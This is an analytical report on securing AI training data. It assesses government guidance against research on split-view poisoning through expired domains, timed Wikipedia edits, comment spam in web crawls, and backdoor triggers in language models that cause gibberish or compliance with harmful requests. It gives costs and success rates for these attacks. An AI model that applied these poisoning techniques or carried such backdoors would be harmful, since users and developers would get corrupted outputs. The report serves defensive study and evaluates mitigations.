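Removing data from a trained model is difficult, so it is better to keep sensitive details out of the training data. Masking replaces them with false but realistic values. A company might change a patient's name and shift the date of birth by a few months, while keeping the overall distribution of ages. If a model later reproduced the record, it would reveal a false name.

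Masking can miss identifying details, such as a name printed on the scan itself or an unusual implant. If the company keeps a table that links false names to real ones, it must protect that table and eventually delete it. NCSC-NZ says that obfuscating data doesn't prevent extraction but can reduce the damage.

### Differential privacy

NCSC-NZ applies this warning to differential privacy too, which is too pessimistic when an organisation uses the technique during training. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set of possible models S,

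Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceeding the limit. With ε = 1 and δ close to zero, adding a patient's scan can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 2.7. If a model would reveal a certain detail 1% of the time without the scan, it could reveal that detail at most about 2.7% of the time with the scan.

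NSA describes the noise as added to the data, but developers usually add it to the updates during model training. They first shrink any record's contribution that exceeds a fixed limit, then sum the contributions and add random noise to the total. The noise makes it hard to tell whether any one record was in the training data.

Google used differential privacy to train a 1-billion-parameter language model from scratch. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The team tested about a million training samples by giving the model 50 tokens from each and checking whether it produced the next 50. They detected no memorisation, but found some in every Gemma model trained without differential privacy.

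Training VaultGemma with differential privacy greatly reduced its performance. It scored 11.2% on a trivia test, compared with 39.8% for the similarly sized Gemma 3 1B, although differences in training recipe may explain part of the gap. Its developers estimated that it was about as useful overall as ordinary models from five years earlier.

The protection also weakens when data repeats. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record under the guarantee. For seven copies of a sequence, the limit becomes 7 × 2 = 14. Since e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million, that is almost no guarantee.

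For most organisations, private fine-tuning is more realistic than private pretraining, but it does not protect data the foundation model has already memorised. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) measured the effect of private fine-tuning on Llama-3.2-1B with two tasks, sorting news by topic (AG News) and judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). The table compares those results with the bound, ignoring δ. The third column gives an attacker's maximum certainty that a record was in the training data, starting from even odds.

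| ε | Largest increase in an outcome's probability | Attacker's maximum certainty | AG News accuracy | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No limit | 100% | 90.1% | 79.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% | 77.1% | 48.3% |
| 5 | 148 times | 99.3% | 76.0% | 47.2% |
| 3 | 20 times | 95.3% | 75.3% | 46.2% |

Most of the accuracy loss comes from using differential privacy at all. Tightening ε from 8 to 3 lowers accuracy by only about two more percentage points and gives a much stronger privacy guarantee, so an organisation that accepts the initial loss has little reason to stop at 8. Even at 3, the formal limit on what an attacker can learn is loose, although real attacks often reveal much less than it allows.

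### An append-only ledger and a duty to erase

A provenance ledger creates a different deletion problem. It is designed so that no one can remove an entry unnoticed, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. If a patient's scan is stored in the ledger, deleting it breaks the chain of hashes and looks like tampering.

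The guidance recommends an append-only database "where feasible" but says that "there may be a need to delete older material that is no longer relevant". It doesn't mention legal duties to erase data or explain how to delete an entry.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, addressed a similar conflict in *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). The board strongly discourages storing readable personal data on a blockchain. Parts of its advice don't apply to chains that a single organisation controls, but it suggests the same safeguards could still be useful there. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* notes that the board doesn't accept the technology's limits as an excuse for breaking the law.

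The usual solution is to keep the scan outside the ledger and record only its hash. The X-ray company encrypts each patient's scans with a separate key. When a patient asks for erasure, the company deletes the scans and destroys the key, which also makes any encrypted backups unreadable. The ledger is unchanged, so its chain still passes every check. As with a drive, this fails if a copy of the key survives.

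An ordinary hash can still reveal information. Anyone with another copy of the scan can hash it and confirm that it was in the dataset. Short records, such as dates of birth, are even easier to identify, because a laptop can hash all of the roughly 36,500 dates in a century in well under a second. The EDPB therefore describes keyed hashes, which nobody can check a guess against without a secret key. If the company uses a different key for each patient and destroys that key on request, the remaining hash is practically useless for guessing the record.

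The rest of the entry stays in the ledger, including the date, the supplier and perhaps a download address that contains a patient number. The company should keep identifying details like patient numbers out of the ledger from the start. After the deletion, an auditor who suspects poisoning can no longer examine the scan or check it against the keyed hash. But if the company recorded which entries it used in each training run, it can still find every model trained on the scan and decide which ones to retrain.

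## The data supply chain: web-scale datasets that others can alter

Unlike the X-ray company, which knows which hospitals its scans come from, an organisation that trains on web-scale data depends on millions of website owners and anonymous editors. Some of them can change the data after a curator has looked at it. NSA and its partners distinguish three kinds of web-scale dataset, and a data consumer can make a different mistake with each.

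| Kind of dataset | Example | What the data consumer wrongly assumes |
|---|---|---|
| List of web addresses ("curated") | LAION-2B, COYO-700M | Each address still serves what the curator saw there |
| Snapshot of a crowd-sourced site ("collected") | Wikipedia | Editors had removed any vandalism before the site saved the copy |
| Open web crawl ("web-crawled") | Common Crawl | Each site's owner wrote the text on its pages |

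The guidance takes its figures on the first two kinds from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023). They assumed an attacker with little money or skill and no inside knowledge, who can't alter the published list or its captions. They also assumed that everyone else in the chain behaves honestly.

### Buying expired domains

LAION-5B lists about five billion images with their captions. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and privacy and copyright concerns also discourage curators from distributing copies. Each data consumer therefore downloads the images from the original websites, perhaps years after the curator saw them.

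Website owners lease their domain names. If an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and control what is returned by every address the dataset lists on that domain. This allows split-view poisoning, in which the curator and the data consumer get different content from the same address. The attacker doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, because every later download gets the new content.

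Carlini and colleagues measured the risk by looking up every domain in ten image datasets. They ran the lookups from two data centres in May 2022 and again in August, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record. They then worked out how much of each dataset an attacker could control for $1,000 by buying the domains with the most images per dollar first. The last column gives their minimum share multiplied by the size of each dataset.

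| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Images under the attacker's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
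| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.55% | 0.02% | 453,000 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1.3 billion | 0.37% | 0.02% | 254,000 |

The paper's text gives the buyable range as 0.02% to 0.79%, which doesn't match its own table.

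Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but new ones can be vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. Its curators had spent nearly a year collecting image addresses, and some of the domains they collected early had expired by the time they published the dataset.

The guidance's lowest figure, $60, is the yearly price of domains holding 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 41,000) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). The prices come from a single registrar in July 2023, so they indicate the order of magnitude, not current prices.

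An attack also works only if people still download the images. The researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the listed images on those domains and at least half of its requests were for listed images. They recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, although the paper is inconsistent about whether this took six or twelve months. Their servers returned only error messages, so nobody received a false image.

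### How 1,000 images changed a model's answer

An attacker who buys a domain can replace an image hosted there but not its caption, which stays in the curator's list. Carlini and colleagues tested whether replacing images alone was enough to poison CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with text.

For a target label such as "apple", the researchers found 1,000 captions containing the word whose images were hosted on domains available to buy. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced all 1,000 images with one unrelated picture, so the model was trained on that picture paired with 1,000 captions about apples. They repeated this for ten labels, using a different picture for each. The trained model gave the false label to six of the ten pictures. Each attack changed about 0.00025% of the dataset, and the domains for all ten labels would have cost at most $1,000.

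In a second test, the researchers paired harmless pictures with captions that LAION's index had marked as unsafe. The CLIP-based safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion then classified nine out of ten of those pictures as unsafe.

These attacks are narrow, since each changes the model's answer about only one picture that the attacker chose. An attacker could still use one to make a platform's filter block a rival's logo, for example. The experiment used exact copies, so a team that removed duplicate images before training would have kept only one copy from each set of 1,000. An attacker would have to vary the picture to avoid this, and the experiment doesn't show how well that works.

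### The search for real attacks

Expired domains are easy to buy, and some of these lists have been public for more than a decade, so someone may already have altered a dataset this way. Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed owner and whose images had changed since the curator listed them. In CC-3M, they checked every domain with more than ten images and found one match. A speculator had bought it, and it returned an advertisement for every image request.

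LAION-400M was harder to check because images often change for innocent reasons. By August 2022, about 183 million of its images looked at least slightly different from the originals. The researchers examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious. This is decent evidence against a large attack on those two datasets before late 2022. The search could have missed an attack with 1,000 images spread over many small domains, and it did not cover later years.

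### What a hash check costs

The agencies want curators to publish a hash of every listed item, and data consumers to discard any download that doesn't match its hash. This check prevents split-view poisoning if the curator computed the hash before the attacker changed the item.

It also discards a great many good images. Carlini and colleagues had an original copy of CC-3M from 2018 and downloaded the same addresses again in 2023:

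| | Images |
|---|---|
| In the original dataset | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Still online, hash matches | 1.1 million |
| Still online, hash doesn't match | 1.8 million |

The discard rule would therefore remove 62% of the images still online and leave a third of the original dataset. Most of the mismatches are probably harmless, because websites often resize images or save them in a new format. An attacker with $1,000 could control about 2,600 images in this dataset, so the rule would discard nearly 700 images for each one the attacker could poison.

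COYO-700M comes with perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes because they describe roughly what an image looks like. Checking images against these hashes would keep most of the resized ones. But the hashes give little protection against deliberate changes, because an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its hash matches the original's.

The researchers' search for real attacks suggests discarding a changed image only if its domain also seems to have changed owner. In CC-3M, only three domains with more than ten images fitted that description, and two of those turned out to have the same owner as before. This rule would miss a hacked website, but it would stop the $60 attack and lose far fewer images than discarding every changed one.

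Hashes also have to come from a copy saved before anyone altered the data. LAION-400M's curators didn't keep the original images, so any hashes for it must come from later downloads, which may already contain swapped images.

The agencies also ask curators to periodically download the items on their lists, verify any that have changed, and remove or flag them. For LAION-400M, a person who spent one second on each of the 183 million changed images would need about 29 working years. A program could do a first pass, but a malicious website could recognise the curator's computer and show it the original image. A hash check by the data consumer would still catch the change.

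### What the curators changed

After Carlini and colleagues warned the curators, six datasets began offering hashes of their images: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the download requests they saw. Most data consumers could therefore run the check without writing code.

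Checking LAION-400M's hashes is optional because, according to the researchers, many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one. Optional checks can go unused. PubFig and FaceScrub, two older face datasets, had included hashes for years, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset verified them. Three large datasets released after the researchers' warning (MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) had no hashes.

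Reviewers of the paper objected that the attack reveals no new weakness because it works only where standard integrity checks are missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked those checks. The reviewers were right about the cryptography, which needed no improvement. But the CC-3M figures show why curators left out such an easy defence, and the guidance recommends it without mentioning its drawback.

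Curators can also withdraw a list, but they can't recall the copies that people have already made. In December 2023 LAION took LAION-5B offline after Stanford researchers found links to child abuse images in it. A cleaned version, published in August 2024, omitted 2,236 links. Anyone who had downloaded the old version had to learn about the problem and remove the images themselves.

### Wikipedia and the timing of snapshots

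Almost anyone can edit Wikipedia articles, and volunteers undo much of the vandalism within minutes. But developers usually train on a snapshot of the whole site, which keeps whatever each article contained when it was copied. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker edits an article just before it is copied, so the false text stays in the snapshot even if editors fix the live article five minutes later.

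The attacker has to predict when the program will reach a particular article. In 2022 Wikipedia's programs copied articles in order of their identification numbers, at a steady pace, and took nearly a day over the English edition. Each article therefore came up at about the same point in every snapshot:

next copy time ≈ start of next snapshot + (last copy time − start of last snapshot)

Suppose the last snapshot began at midnight and reached the article on a certain medicine at 09:40. If the next one begins at 02:00, it should reach the article at about 11:40. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, publishes the start times but not the time each article was copied. The attacker can work that out from the public record of edits. If the last snapshot includes an edit made to one article at 09:35 but leaves out an edit made to the next article at 09:45, the program must have copied both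 articles between those times.

Carlini and colleagues could predict the copy time to within about an hour. They examined 18 months of edits and found that about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit they undid. Many edits made shortly before the copy time would therefore still have been in place when the program copied the page.

Their final estimate is much lower, at 6.5%, because their assumptions about timing were unfavorable to the attacker. When they knew only a range of possible copy times, they counted an edit as too late unless it came before the earliest time, and as reverted if editors would have undone it by the latest.

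The guidance reports that attackers could poison "as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia". This figure is the average chance that a single well-timed edit gets into the snapshot. To poison 6.5% of the English edition, an attacker would have had to edit all of its roughly 6.5 million articles in a day, or about 75 every second. The guidance leaves out the estimate's assumption that Wikipedia has no other defences. The researchers expect that limits on editing speed and bans on internet addresses would keep an attacker well below 6.5%.

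The realistic danger is an attack on a few chosen articles. An attacker who edits 100 articles once each could expect six or seven of the edits to end up in the dataset, if nobody blocks the account first. Editing the same article repeatedly would raise the chance that one of the edits is included.

Smaller editions of Wikipedia are often easier to attack. Among the 35 other languages the researchers studied, the estimate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Of these, 22 were easier to poison than English. Programs copy a small edition faster and more steadily, so an attacker can time an edit more precisely. Models for these languages also tend to depend more on Wikipedia, because there is less other text to train on.

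### Random order and a review period

The agencies suggest that Wikipedia copy its articles in a random order. An attacker would then have to keep a false edit in place for up to a day. With an average of 2.5 hours before editors catch vandalism, and a snapshot spread over 24 hours, the chance that the program copies an article during those 2.5 hours is

2.5 / 24 ≈ 10.4%

Random order would protect about 90% of the attacked articles. The remaining 10.4% isn't comparable with the 6.5% estimated without this defence, because only the 6.5% includes the pessimistic assumptions about timing. A fairer comparison is with the 32% of reversions that take more than an hour, which suggests that random order would cut the attacker's success to about a third of what it would otherwise be. It would be little extra burden for Wikimedia, since a snapshot already takes nearly a day, but the order has to stay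 secret until the program finishes.

The agencies also suggest "freezing edits" until reviewers have checked them. Taken literally, this would lock Wikipedia, which people edit every second. Carlini and colleagues describe a less disruptive version in which Wikimedia delays releasing a snapshot while people keep editing the live site. If a trusted editor undoes a change during the next day, Wikimedia also undoes it in the snapshot. Only reversals by trusted editors count, because an attacker could otherwise use the process to delete good text. Editors undo about 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day delay would cut the share left in the snapshot from about 50% to 10%.

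Neither defence does much against an edit that looks correct to a human. If nobody notices a slightly wrong dosage for six months, every snapshot taken in that time will include it.

### What Wikimedia changed

Wikimedia has since stopped publishing snapshots twice a month, the schedule the guidance describes, although for other reasons. It dropped the mid-month edition in January 2026, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a page on Phabricator, Wikimedia's public task tracker. This gives attackers fewer chances. If an edit has a 6.5% chance of getting into each snapshot, an attacker who tries once per snapshot has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in a year with 24 snapshots, but about 55% in a year with 12.

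Wikimedia is also moving to a new system, which it recommends as more stable. The new files draw on a table of every article's current text that Wikimedia updates daily, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*. An attacker would presumably have to time an edit to one of these updates instead of the article's turn in a queue, and it is unclear whether the updates are harder to predict. The file of current articles, a common starting point for language datasets, still comes from the old system. None of the announced changes adds a random order or a review period.

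A data consumer can create its own review period. Wikimedia Foundation's *Analytics Datasets* offers a monthly history that marks which edits other editors later reverted. Suppose the contractor wants to fine-tune its model on Wikipedia's engineering articles. It can download the January snapshot, wait for the February history, and remove any article whose January version includes an edit that somebody has since reverted. This delays the project by a month and removes some articles that were the subject of honest disputes, but these are minor drawbacks for a reference work.

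The agencies tell data consumers to use only snapshots "verified by a trusted party", but don't name one. In 2025, Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service, introduced models that score content quality. These scores may help filter out crude vandalism, but they are not proof that a snapshot is clean.

Old snapshots can also stay in use long after Wikipedia has corrected its articles. In *Introducing Wikipedia Monthly*, Kamali (2025) complained that the official Wikipedia dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, dated from 2023. A false edit in that copy would have remained there for more than 18 months after Wikipedia corrected it.

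Some AI developers scrape the live site instead of using the snapshots. An attacker can't look up when they will do this, but the developers collect any vandalism on the page at that moment, and there is no published common copy for others to check.

### Comments on the open web

A web crawler follows links and saves the pages it finds. Nobody approves the pages before an open crawl such as Common Crawl saves them, so there is no trusted original to hash. A hash of the finished archive shows only that the data consumer received the same pages as everyone else.

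A web page may include text that its owner didn't write, such as comments. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who uses automated accounts to post comments on other people's websites. Such an attacker doesn't need to buy a domain or time an edit. To avoid posting on real sites, the researchers took pages from a December 2025 crawl, replaced existing comments with short poisoned ones, and ran the pages through the public tools that prepare data for the open language model Olmo 3.

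| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page passes basic rules, such as limits on length and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

The three filters together keep 5.5% of the pages that reach them. Multiplying the rates for all five steps gives about 0.13% of crawled pages (the paper's introduction says 0.15%). The filters apply to whole pages and mostly reject them for reasons unrelated to the comment. Pages with their original comments passed at a similar rate, 7.2%, and rewriting the poisoned comments with an AI model's help didn't significantly increase how often they got through.

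Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Olmo 3's data (0.067%). This comparison makes the attack look larger than it is, because a poisoned comment averages 37.5 words on somebody else's page, while a Wikipedia document is a whole article. The 0.13% also assumes that the attacker can post on every page with comments. The researchers found that only about 23% of such pages accept comments without an account, which would lower the figure to 0.03%.

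The number of comments an attacker needs is more worrying. Earlier research planted a backdoor in language models with 250 poisoned documents. The researchers calculate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and 1 million web pages to get 250 into the final data, but that includes pages without comments, which an attacker can skip. About 4% of comments placed on suitable pages survive both extraction and filtering, so roughly 6,300 comments would be enough if the crawler visited all of those pages. Software can post that many quickly, although spam filters would stop some.

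Advertising networks also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but attackers could not use them to get text into Common Crawl. The researchers found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in the crawl, because Common Crawl saves each page before a reader's browser fills the slots.

### Whether the comments change a model

The researchers also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data with comments that favoured one name over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often each model preferred the favoured name in new sentences, with 50% meaning no preference.

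The poison rates tested ranged from 0.001% to 0.1% of the training text. The middle rate, 0.01%, is probably closest to what comments could achieve. If an average page has 500 words, 37.5-word comments on 0.13% of pages would make up about 0.01% of the text. At this rate, the largest model preferred the favoured name 71.2% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model.

Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the model to answer users' requests. The poisoned model then scored 54.6% and the clean one 51.3%, a gap that could be chance on a test with 20 questions for each pair of names. The smallest model kept more of its bias. Commercial models are far larger than any of these, so the trend is mildly reassuring about attacks that try to shift opinions. It may not hold for a hidden trigger, which ordinary fine-tuning may never activate.

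Developers can make this route harder by removing comments when they extract a page's text, though this also removes useful discussions. They could also compare two crawls of the same page and treat newly added comments with more suspicion. Some developers already have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. In the researchers' test, this removed about 99% of garbled text and 93% of trigger phrases, but 65% of the fluent false claims survived because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning of the original, even when it is false.

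### Agreement among many websites

For open crawls, NSA recommends "consensus-based approaches". For example, a developer could trust an image and its caption only if the same pair appears on many different websites, so that one hacked page would have no effect.

This defence depends on how easily an attacker can get the same material onto many sites. If the rule requires 20 websites, an attacker could register 20 domains at $10 each, for a total of $200 a year. Companies that manipulate search rankings already own networks of sites that could be used this way. An attacker who posts comments doesn't need to own any sites. If 4% of comments survive, about 500 comments would leave 20 copies of a claim in the data, all on the domains of honest owners. The developer could count owners instead of domains, but this wouldn't help against comments, and many owners hide their identity.

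The rule also excludes most of what makes the web valuable. It could exclude an engineer's account of repairing a rare pump because it appears on only one page, and could accept a popular hoax that appears on thousands. Languages with few websites would lose the most. Consensus is therefore more useful for verifying a small number of checkable facts, such as a drug's maximum dose, than for filtering all training data.

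Checking whether material is repeated across sites also conflicts with the agencies' advice to remove duplicates, because removing them deletes the copies the check relies on. A developer can do both by first counting the sites that carry the material, then keeping one copy and a record of the count.

### Whether to avoid crawled data

The agencies advise organisations that lack the resources for "the necessary due diligence" not to use web-crawled datasets until some form of trust infrastructure exists. They don't define either term. If due diligence means confirming that a dataset contains no malicious material, nobody can do it for billions of pages. If it means running good filters, a small team can download the same public tools that Olmo 3's developers used, but 5.5% of the poisoned pages would still get through.

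Most organisations with small budgets adapt a foundation model rather than train one from scratch, and the model's developer has usually already chosen to train on a web crawl. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplies 97% of the available documents in Olmo 3's data and all of the documents in the widely used open datasets DCLM and FineWeb. Applied strictly, the advice would therefore rule out nearly every capable model on the market.

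The agencies' advice makes more sense for data an organisation adds itself. The contractor might want to supplement its 5,000 documents with 50,000 pages about truck maintenance from a web crawl. Nobody on its staff has time to read them, and a false torque setting from an anonymous comment could end up in an answer to a mechanic. The manufacturers' manuals would contain much of the same information, and the contractor could check who published them, so it would lose little by following the advice.

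## Poisoned training data: how little is enough and what removes it

An attacker who gets material into a training set, for instance by buying a domain or posting comments, still needs enough of it to change the model. NSA and its partners recommend anomaly detection, data sanitisation, extra clean data and ensembles of models as defences. How well each defence works depends largely on what the attacker wants.

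### Three aims of poisoning

NIST's (2025) classification of attacks on AI systems divides data poisoning by the attacker's aim. The examples below use a hypothetical spam filter that checks both words and links.

| Aim | Effect on the spam filter | Do ordinary tests reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Degrade the whole model (availability poisoning) | It blocks so much legitimate mail that the owner switches it off | Usually, because accuracy falls sharply |
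| Change a few chosen outputs (targeted poisoning) | It lets through one particular fraudulent invoice | Only if the test set contains something very similar |
| Plant a hidden response (backdoor poisoning) | It lets through any message that contains a chosen phrase | Only if a tester happens to use the phrase |

The attack on CLIP described earlier was targeted, since each set of false images changed the model's answer about one picture. NIST calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against. A backdoor is more flexible because the attacker can add the trigger to any input, but the attacker must then get that input to the finished model.

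Attackers can also use poisoning to steal training data. In the study by Furukawa and Oprea, the 50 poisoned examples made the model leak other people's training questions and left its usefulness almost unchanged.

NIST lists three real cases of poisoning. In 2016 users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day. Attackers also sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's spam filter, and someone submitted near-copies of a ransomware program to VirusTotal so that the service would misclassify the ransomware. All three systems kept learning from new input after release, which gave attackers an easy way to poison them.

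On 9 November, NIST (2026) announced a draft of the next edition of the classification. The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), focuses on attacks on agents (AI systems that take actions, such as running programs) and has a new index of these attacks. Comments close on 18 December. The May 2025 guidance was already one edition behind when it came out, because it cites the 2023 edition even though NIST had published a newer one two months earlier.

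### Adversarial examples are a different problem

NSA lists adversarial examples beside data poisoning and writes that malicious actors may introduce them "into datasets", which blurs a useful distinction between the two. In NIST's terms, an adversarial example is an input that an attacker alters to fool a trained model, without needing access to the training data.

The original spam filter flags any message with more than 3.5 links, so a spammer who cuts a message from 5 links to 3 gets it through. The training data is clean and the threshold is correct, so checking signatures and provenance records or searching for poisoned samples would reveal nothing wrong.

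The defences differ too. Against adversarial examples, an organisation can test the model on altered inputs before release and monitor the inputs it receives afterwards. It can also add correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data so that the model learns to resist them.

### 250 documents at every size tested

Researchers used to describe a poisoner's power mainly as the percentage of the training data the poisoner controlled. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, mostly assumed 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents of that length could be enough to poison a model.

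The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes. Half of the models received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing. The other 36, all in the two smaller sizes, received half or double that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase into each model's training data. A successful attack would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

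| Parameters | Training tokens at 20 per parameter | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the researchers saw no successful attack with 100. They measured success by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each next token. An increase of 50 already means noticeably damaged text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

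Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. The same was true for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. The poisoned Llama did about as well on standard benchmarks as a clean one. Phrases that resembled the trigger usually didn't set off the harmful behavior, so a tester who guessed the phrase almost correctly would probably notice nothing.

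These experiments leave several gaps. Producing gibberish is far less dangerous than, for example, writing insecure code on command. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and commercial developers often use much more text per parameter. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter, while Souly and colleagues used at most about 40. They also didn't check whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

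The 2024 work partly answers that last question. Zhang and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion parameters, then trained the models to be helpful and safe. Attacks that made the models produce gibberish, reveal the user's prompt, or favour one product or false fact over another still had a measurable effect. A fourth attack, a trigger for obeying harmful requests, did not survive. The gibberish attack persisted even when only 0.001% of 100 billion tokens were poisoned. That is a million tokens, a little over twice the 420,000 in 250 of the later study's documents. So a gibberish backdoor of roughly this size might well survive such training, but there is less reason to expect a more harmful one to.

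The earlier estimate that about 6,300 web comments would leave 250 in the training data counts each comment as one of these documents. But a comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, one thirty-fourth of a 1,680-token document. That leaves room for a trigger and very little gibberish, so it may take many more than 250 comments to teach the model the same thing.

### Adding clean data

One of NSA's recommendations is to add clean training data until it "outnumbers" the poisoned samples and the model "forgets" them. This works well on the original spam filter. The attacker's three messages with 9 links each had raised the threshold from 3.5 links to 5.5. If the team adds 97 clean messages that, like the original three, average 1 link, the average for mail labelled "legitimate" becomes

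(100 × 1 + 3 × 9) / 103 ≈ 1.23

and the threshold drops to about 3.6. The filter catches spam with 5 links again.

Now suppose the filter also passes any message containing a word that appeared only in training mail labelled legitimate. The attacker puts the rare word "quillwort" in all three poisoned messages, so every training message with that word is labelled legitimate. The 97 new messages don't change this because none of them contains the word. To dilute the backdoor, the team would need to add spam that contains the trigger, but it doesn't know the trigger.

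This probably explains much of what Souly and colleagues saw, since clean text almost never contains the trigger, and so the model learns nothing from it about what should follow the trigger. They suggest another reason is that larger models can learn from fewer examples.

The agencies limit their advice to cases where the poisoned examples are "small in number". That condition is sensible, but 250 poisoned documents in 260 billion tokens surely meet it, and the backdoor still worked. The attack failed with 100 documents, so a small enough number seems harmless, but the extra clean data in the larger models' training sets didn't protect them from 250.

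NSA proposes getting more data through data augmentation, which creates slightly altered copies of existing samples. But a team that can't tell poisoned records from clean ones will copy both. If it makes ten copies of every record, the poisoned share stays the same and the number of poisoned records rises, which may even help the attacker. Augmentation dilutes the poison only if the team copies records it already knows are clean.

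Dilution does seem to work against some attacks on language models. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested fine-tuning data that appeared only to teach short answers but also gave models a hidden preference, such as one for Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. Doubling the poisoned examples from 2,000 to 4,000 made little difference to the effect when the clean examples also doubled, from 3,000 to 6,000, which kept the poisoned share at 40%.

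| Attack | Stage | What its success depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for gibberish (Souly and colleagues) | Pretraining | Number of poisoned documents |
| Trigger for harmful answers (Souly and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | Number of poisoned examples |
| Leaking other people's data (Furukawa and Oprea) | Fine-tuning | Apparently number, since dataset size made little difference |
| Hidden preference (Draganov and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | Share of the data |

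The results may differ because a hidden preference comes from a slight slant across thousands of ordinary answers, which clean answers can average out, much as they did with the links in the spam filter. If so, an organisation can expect extra clean data to help against general bias but shouldn't rely on it against a backdoor.

Draganov and colleagues poisoned the entire dataset in most of their tests, and their backdoor version used equal parts poisoned and clean data. The supplier of a complete fine-tuning dataset could carry out these attacks, but a stranger who contributes a few records to a large collection couldn't.

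The agencies add that extra data can't help a model that has already finished training, which may be too pessimistic. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened. How fast it weakened depended on how they had spread the poison through the data. With only three such comparisons, they drew no firm conclusion about what makes a backdoor last.

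### Anomaly detection and sanitisation

NSA also recommends searching the training data for statistically unusual items and removing them before training. The attacker's three messages look easy to find this way, because 9 links is far more than the 0, 1 and 2 in the legitimate messages. The legitimate messages average 1 link, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 0.8, so a message with 9 links is almost ten standard deviations above the average.

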